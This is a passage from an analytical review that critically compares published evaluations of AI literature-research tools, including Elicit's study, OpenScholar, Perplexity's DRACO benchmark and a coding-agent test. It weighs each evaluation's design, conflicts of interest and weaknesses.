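Elicit's 2025 evaluation of its own reports is closer to what a social scientist needs. Elicit recruited 17 researchers with PhDs, in fields including economics and organizational psychology as well as neuroscience, ecology and engineering. The researchers chose questions in their areas of expertise and compared Elicit's reports with those from three deep-research tools and two academic tools, Undermind and Ai2 Scholar QA.

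| System | Reports | Overall quality (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 29 | 7.3 |
| Undermind | 29 | 6.8 |
| OpenAI's deep-research tool | 28 | 6.1 |
| Ai2 Scholar QA | 26 | 5.4 |
| Perplexity's deep-research tool | 26 | 4.6 |
| Google's deep-research tool (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 11 | 3.9 |

The researchers also estimated how many hours each tool would save them on a systematic review. The median estimate was 16 hours for Elicit, 12 for Undermind and 6 for OpenAI's tool. Elicit describes all its leads on this measure as statistically robust. However, nobody timed the work, and individual estimates ranged from 0 to 960 hours.

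Elicit barely led on accuracy. Each researcher picked the five most important claims in a report and gave one point for each correct claim and half a point for each claim with minor errors. Elicit averaged 4.3 out of 5, while OpenAI's tool and Scholar QA both averaged 4.2. Undermind scored highest for how well the citations supported these claims, at 4.0 against Elicit's 3.8. Elicit also scored slightly higher than its rivals for the accuracy of the main answer, but most of those differences were not significant.

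Elicit concludes that several tools performed "statistically equivalently" on the five claims. But fewer than 30 pairs of reports, some from the same researcher, are too few to establish equivalence.

The evaluation is therefore evidence that these researchers found Elicit's reports more useful, but not that the reports were more accurate. It also does not measure recall, because nobody compared the reports with a list of relevant studies. At most, a researcher who knows the field well might notice a missing study and lower the overall score.

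Several parts of the design could have favored Elicit. The researchers produced the rival reports themselves, so they knew which tool had written each report. Elicit told them to make each rival's report roughly equivalent to its own, which made Elicit's format the standard. The question about hours saved was about systematic reviews, the kind of work that inspired Elicit Reports. Elicit also paid the researchers and used the same people for several rounds, so they saw its product improve.

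Elicit took some sensible precautions. It recruited researchers who weren't active users at the time and required them to justify their ratings. The researchers chose the questions, so Elicit couldn't tune its system to them. Elicit also published what the researchers preferred about its rivals, including better introductions, a wider range of papers and fuller discussion of research gaps. It acknowledges the payments, the repeated rounds and the small samples as limitations.

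Blind grading would be the most useful addition. The researchers praised Elicit's tables and its quotations from sources, and these may have raised their scores for everything else.

All of these products are also old now. Google's deep-research tool, for example, had moved from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro by April 2026.

### OpenScholar and the human experts

Scholar QA, one of Elicit's rivals, grew out of OpenScholar, according to *Now in Nature* (2026) by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OpenScholar, which Ai2 built with the University of Washington, searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticizes the draft, looks for more papers where it finds gaps, and revises.

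The team tested it on ScholarQABench, a benchmark it made for this purpose. University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) describes about 3,000 questions and 250 long answers, which experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience had written. A program scored the systems' answers for qualities such as accuracy and relevance. Sixteen scientists then compared some of the answers with the human ones:

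| System | How often the scientists preferred it to the human answer |
|---|---|
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 51% |
| OpenScholar's method with GPT-4o | 70% |
| GPT-4o on its own | 32% |

OpenScholar with its own model practically tied with the experts. Comparing the last two rows is more informative because both systems used GPT-4o. Adding OpenScholar's database and method raised the preference rate by 38 points, so the improvement can't have come from a better language model.

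But GPT-4o on its own was a weak rival, because it invented 78% to 90% of its citations in the team's tests. The result shows that a model does far better with a library of papers than from memory, but not that OpenScholar's method is better than ordinary web search or a deep-research tool. The team also tested PaperQA2, another tool for synthesizing literature. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports OpenScholar's lead in correctness as 5.5% over PaperQA2 and 6.1% over GPT-4o.

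Those leads are small compared with the differences in preference, and length may be part of the reason. Times Higher Education reported that the human answers averaged 424 words, while those from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447. The *Nature* paper attributes the scientists' preference mainly to the greater breadth and depth of OpenScholar's answers. The experts might have matched that if they had written 1,000 words.

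Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, objects in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* that the study compared OpenScholar with outdated systems. It did not test GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or the commercial deep-research tools, and Turner considers it unclear whether OpenScholar would still have an advantage over them. Elicit's evaluation provides weak evidence that it might not, since Scholar QA matched OpenAI's early deep-research tool on the accuracy of the main claims but scored lower for overall quality.

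The OpenScholar team built both the system and the benchmark, so it could have favored questions that suit a search of academic papers. OpenScholar is free, so the team mostly stands to gain reputation. It took the strongest precaution of the four owners by releasing the model, the index of papers and the benchmark, so anyone can rerun the test with newer rivals. The computer-science questions have since developed into part of AstaBench, a test suite for scientific research agents.

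Someone repeating the study in economics or sociology would need new questions and probably a different collection, because OpenScholar's collection leaves out books and paywalled articles.

### Perplexity's test of Perplexity

Unlike the OpenScholar study, *DRACO* (2026) included the commercial tools. Perplexity built this benchmark from its users' requests and ranked its own deep-research tool first. The 100 tasks cover ten areas, including finance, shopping, law, medicine and academic questions.

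Perplexity started with 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025. A language model removed personal details and then made the requests more specific, for example by adding a time period, a comparison or the user's profession. After another model filtered the results, Perplexity selected 100 tasks to match the mix of subjects its users ask about.

Twenty-six experts, among them doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and designers, helped to write the rubrics. Each task has about 39 criteria on average, roughly half of them about facts. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each report met each criterion. These are the scores from February 2026:

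| System | Overall | Factual accuracy | Citation quality | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's tool (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 67.9% | 64.6% | 82.8% |
| Perplexity's tool (Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 62.9% | 62.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code | 59.8% | 57.9% | 56.2% | 72.0% |
| Google's tool | 59.0% | 54.9% | 51.5% | 72.7% |
| OpenAI's tool (o3) | 52.1% | 51.4% | 45.8% | 73.5% |
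| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code | 46.7% | 46.7% | 42.1% | 56.3% |
| OpenAI's tool (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 39.7% | 42.5% | 54.1% |

The column headings are easy to misread. "Factual accuracy" is the weighted share of expected facts that a report states correctly, so it is closer to recall than to the share of a report's claims that are true. Each task's rubric lists about 20 facts to include but, on average, only 0.4 factual mistakes to avoid, so a report could make several false statements that the rubric doesn't list without losing points. "Citation quality" mainly measures whether the report cites the right primary sources, which is different from citation accuracy.

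The academic questions are the most relevant to social science, and all the full-size deep-research tools did well on them. But these questions probably make up only about a dozen of the 100 tasks, judging by the published counts of criteria. The paper's standard deviations, which are under half a point, measure only how much the overall scores changed when the judge graded the same reports again. They don't include the much larger uncertainty from sampling so few academic questions.

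Some of Perplexity's choices put its own tool at a disadvantage. It found difficult requests partly by looking for users who had reacted badly to its answers, so the sample should contain more of Perplexity's failures than of its rivals'. It also filtered tasks using only its own tool's scores. If the tool scored above 90% on a task's rubric, Perplexity sent the task back for revision, which happened to about 45% of the tasks.

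Other choices also favored Perplexity. The extra details in the tasks were of a kind associated with successful results on Perplexity, and its developers had presumably spent years improving the product for these users. Perplexity also compared its current product with older versions of OpenAI's tool, accessed through the API. The o3 version dated from June 2025, while Claude Opus 4.6 was new in February 2026.

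The age of the model could explain much of Perplexity's 18-point lead over OpenAI's tool. Without Perplexity's system, Claude improved by 13 points between Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and Opus 4.6. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that Perplexity's tool would have beaten the one in ChatGPT, which moved to GPT-5.2 that same month.

Perplexity had two more models grade the reports as a check, and its tool came first with all three judges, so a biased judge is unlikely to explain the result. The paper describes the order of the systems as stable, but OpenAI's o3 tool and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places under both added judges. The scores varied far more than the order did, and Perplexity's best version got 50.4% from GPT-5.2 and 75.5% from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

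Later scores on *DRACO* have the same problem. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a public list last updated in June, puts Claude Mythos 5 first with 86.4%. Anthropic ran that test on its own model and used another Claude model as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in Anthropic's test but 58.8% in one run by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

OpenRouter's test comes closest to an independent rerun, because OpenRouter did not write the benchmark or make the Claude models. But OpenRouter was promoting its own product, Fusion, which combines several models, and it acknowledges that its scores cannot be compared with Perplexity's because it used a different judge. In Steel.dev's list, every score for the Perplexity, OpenAI and Google deep-research tools still comes from Perplexity's paper.

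### General agents and research products

*DRACO* also offers some evidence on whether a research product improves on the model inside it. Perplexity's tool and the plain version of Claude used the same two models, and the plain version could search the web and run code. Perplexity's tool led by this many points:

| Model in both systems | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
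|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

The product helped in every case, but by much less with the newer model. A larger budget probably wasn't the main reason for its lead with Opus 4.6, because the product read only about 13% more text than the plain version. But Perplexity wrote the instructions for both systems and had far more reason to perfect the ones for its own product. Two models are also too few to predict that the advantage will keep shrinking.

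FutureSearch's 2025 results show that a company's research product can be worse than a simple agent with the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in FutureSearch's simple agent than in Anthropic's own web products, probably in part because the agent could read PDFs. But ChatGPT with o3 did noticeably better than o3 in the simple agent.

More recently, Kalelioğlu (2026), in *AI Deep Research*, compared four coding agents with Exa Agent, a product built for research, on 20 business briefs. The briefs covered subjects such as choosing a supplier and following regulations. AIMultiple, a technology-industry website, published the tests in September.

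| Agent | Requirement score | Required facts included | Cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 79.0% | 46.8% | $13.38 | 42 minutes |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 77.5% | 48.0% | $17.56 | 36 minutes |
| Grok CLI (xAI) | 69.9% | 38.0% | $1.91 | 13 minutes |
| Exa Agent | 58.4% | 22.5% | $1.00 | 5.5 minutes |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 56.5% | 25.0% | $0.58 | 7 minutes |

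The top three agents' leads over Exa Agent remained significant after Holm's correction. But the budgets were very unequal, with Codex costing 13 times as much per task as Exa Agent. The results therefore compare the tools as sold and can't show which design is better for the same money. The closest to a fair comparison is with Grok CLI, which scored 11.5 points higher than Exa Agent at about twice the cost.

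The grading may also have favored the top three agents, because the companies that made them also made the judges. Models from OpenAI and xAI graded the reports, and one from Anthropic settled their disagreements. Kalelioğlu removed identifying details, but model judges can still score reports from their own model family higher. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The judges had less freedom when checking the list of required facts, and Exa Agent still scored less than half as much as Codex or Claude Code on that check.

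Nobody in this test checked whether the cited pages supported the claims, and the task was a business brief rather than a literature review. Exa Agent is also general-purpose, unlike an agent with a database of randomized trials. The result still shows that a current coding agent can be a strong baseline.

### The four comparisons side by side

| | Bosse and colleagues | Elicit | OpenScholar | *DRACO* |
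|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | FutureSearch, which sells research | Elicit, which sells one of the tools | Ai2 and the University of Washington, which built the winner | Perplexity, which sells the winner |
| Questions | 89 web-research tasks (66 for products) | 29, chosen by the researchers | About 3,000, from four sciences | 100, from Perplexity's users |
| Systems | 11 web products; a simple agent with 12 models | Elicit, three deep-research tools, two academic tools | OpenScholar, GPT-4o, PaperQA2, other models, human experts | Deep-research tools from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI; Claude with search |
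| Graders | Fixed answers, with some help from models | 17 paid researchers who knew which tool was which | A program and 16 scientists | Three model judges using experts' rubrics |
| Main result | ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary search came first | Elicit rated most useful, but hardly more accurate | Preferred to human answers 51% or 70% of the time | Perplexity first, with 70.5% |
| Best safeguard | Answers worked out in advance; own product not entered | Researchers chose the questions | Open model, papers and benchmark | Same winner with all three judges |
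| Main weakness | One run per product; short factual tasks | No blinding; small sample | Weak rivals; longer answers than the humans' | Older OpenAI models; few penalties for false claims |
| Later tests | By FutureSearch, without commercial tools | None by Elicit in the 2025 evaluation | Computer-science part developed into a piece of AstaBench | Mostly by AI companies on their own models |
| Use for social science | Finding and checking single facts | Usefulness to researchers, including some social scientists | Value of searching a library of papers | Coverage of expected facts on about 12 academic questions |
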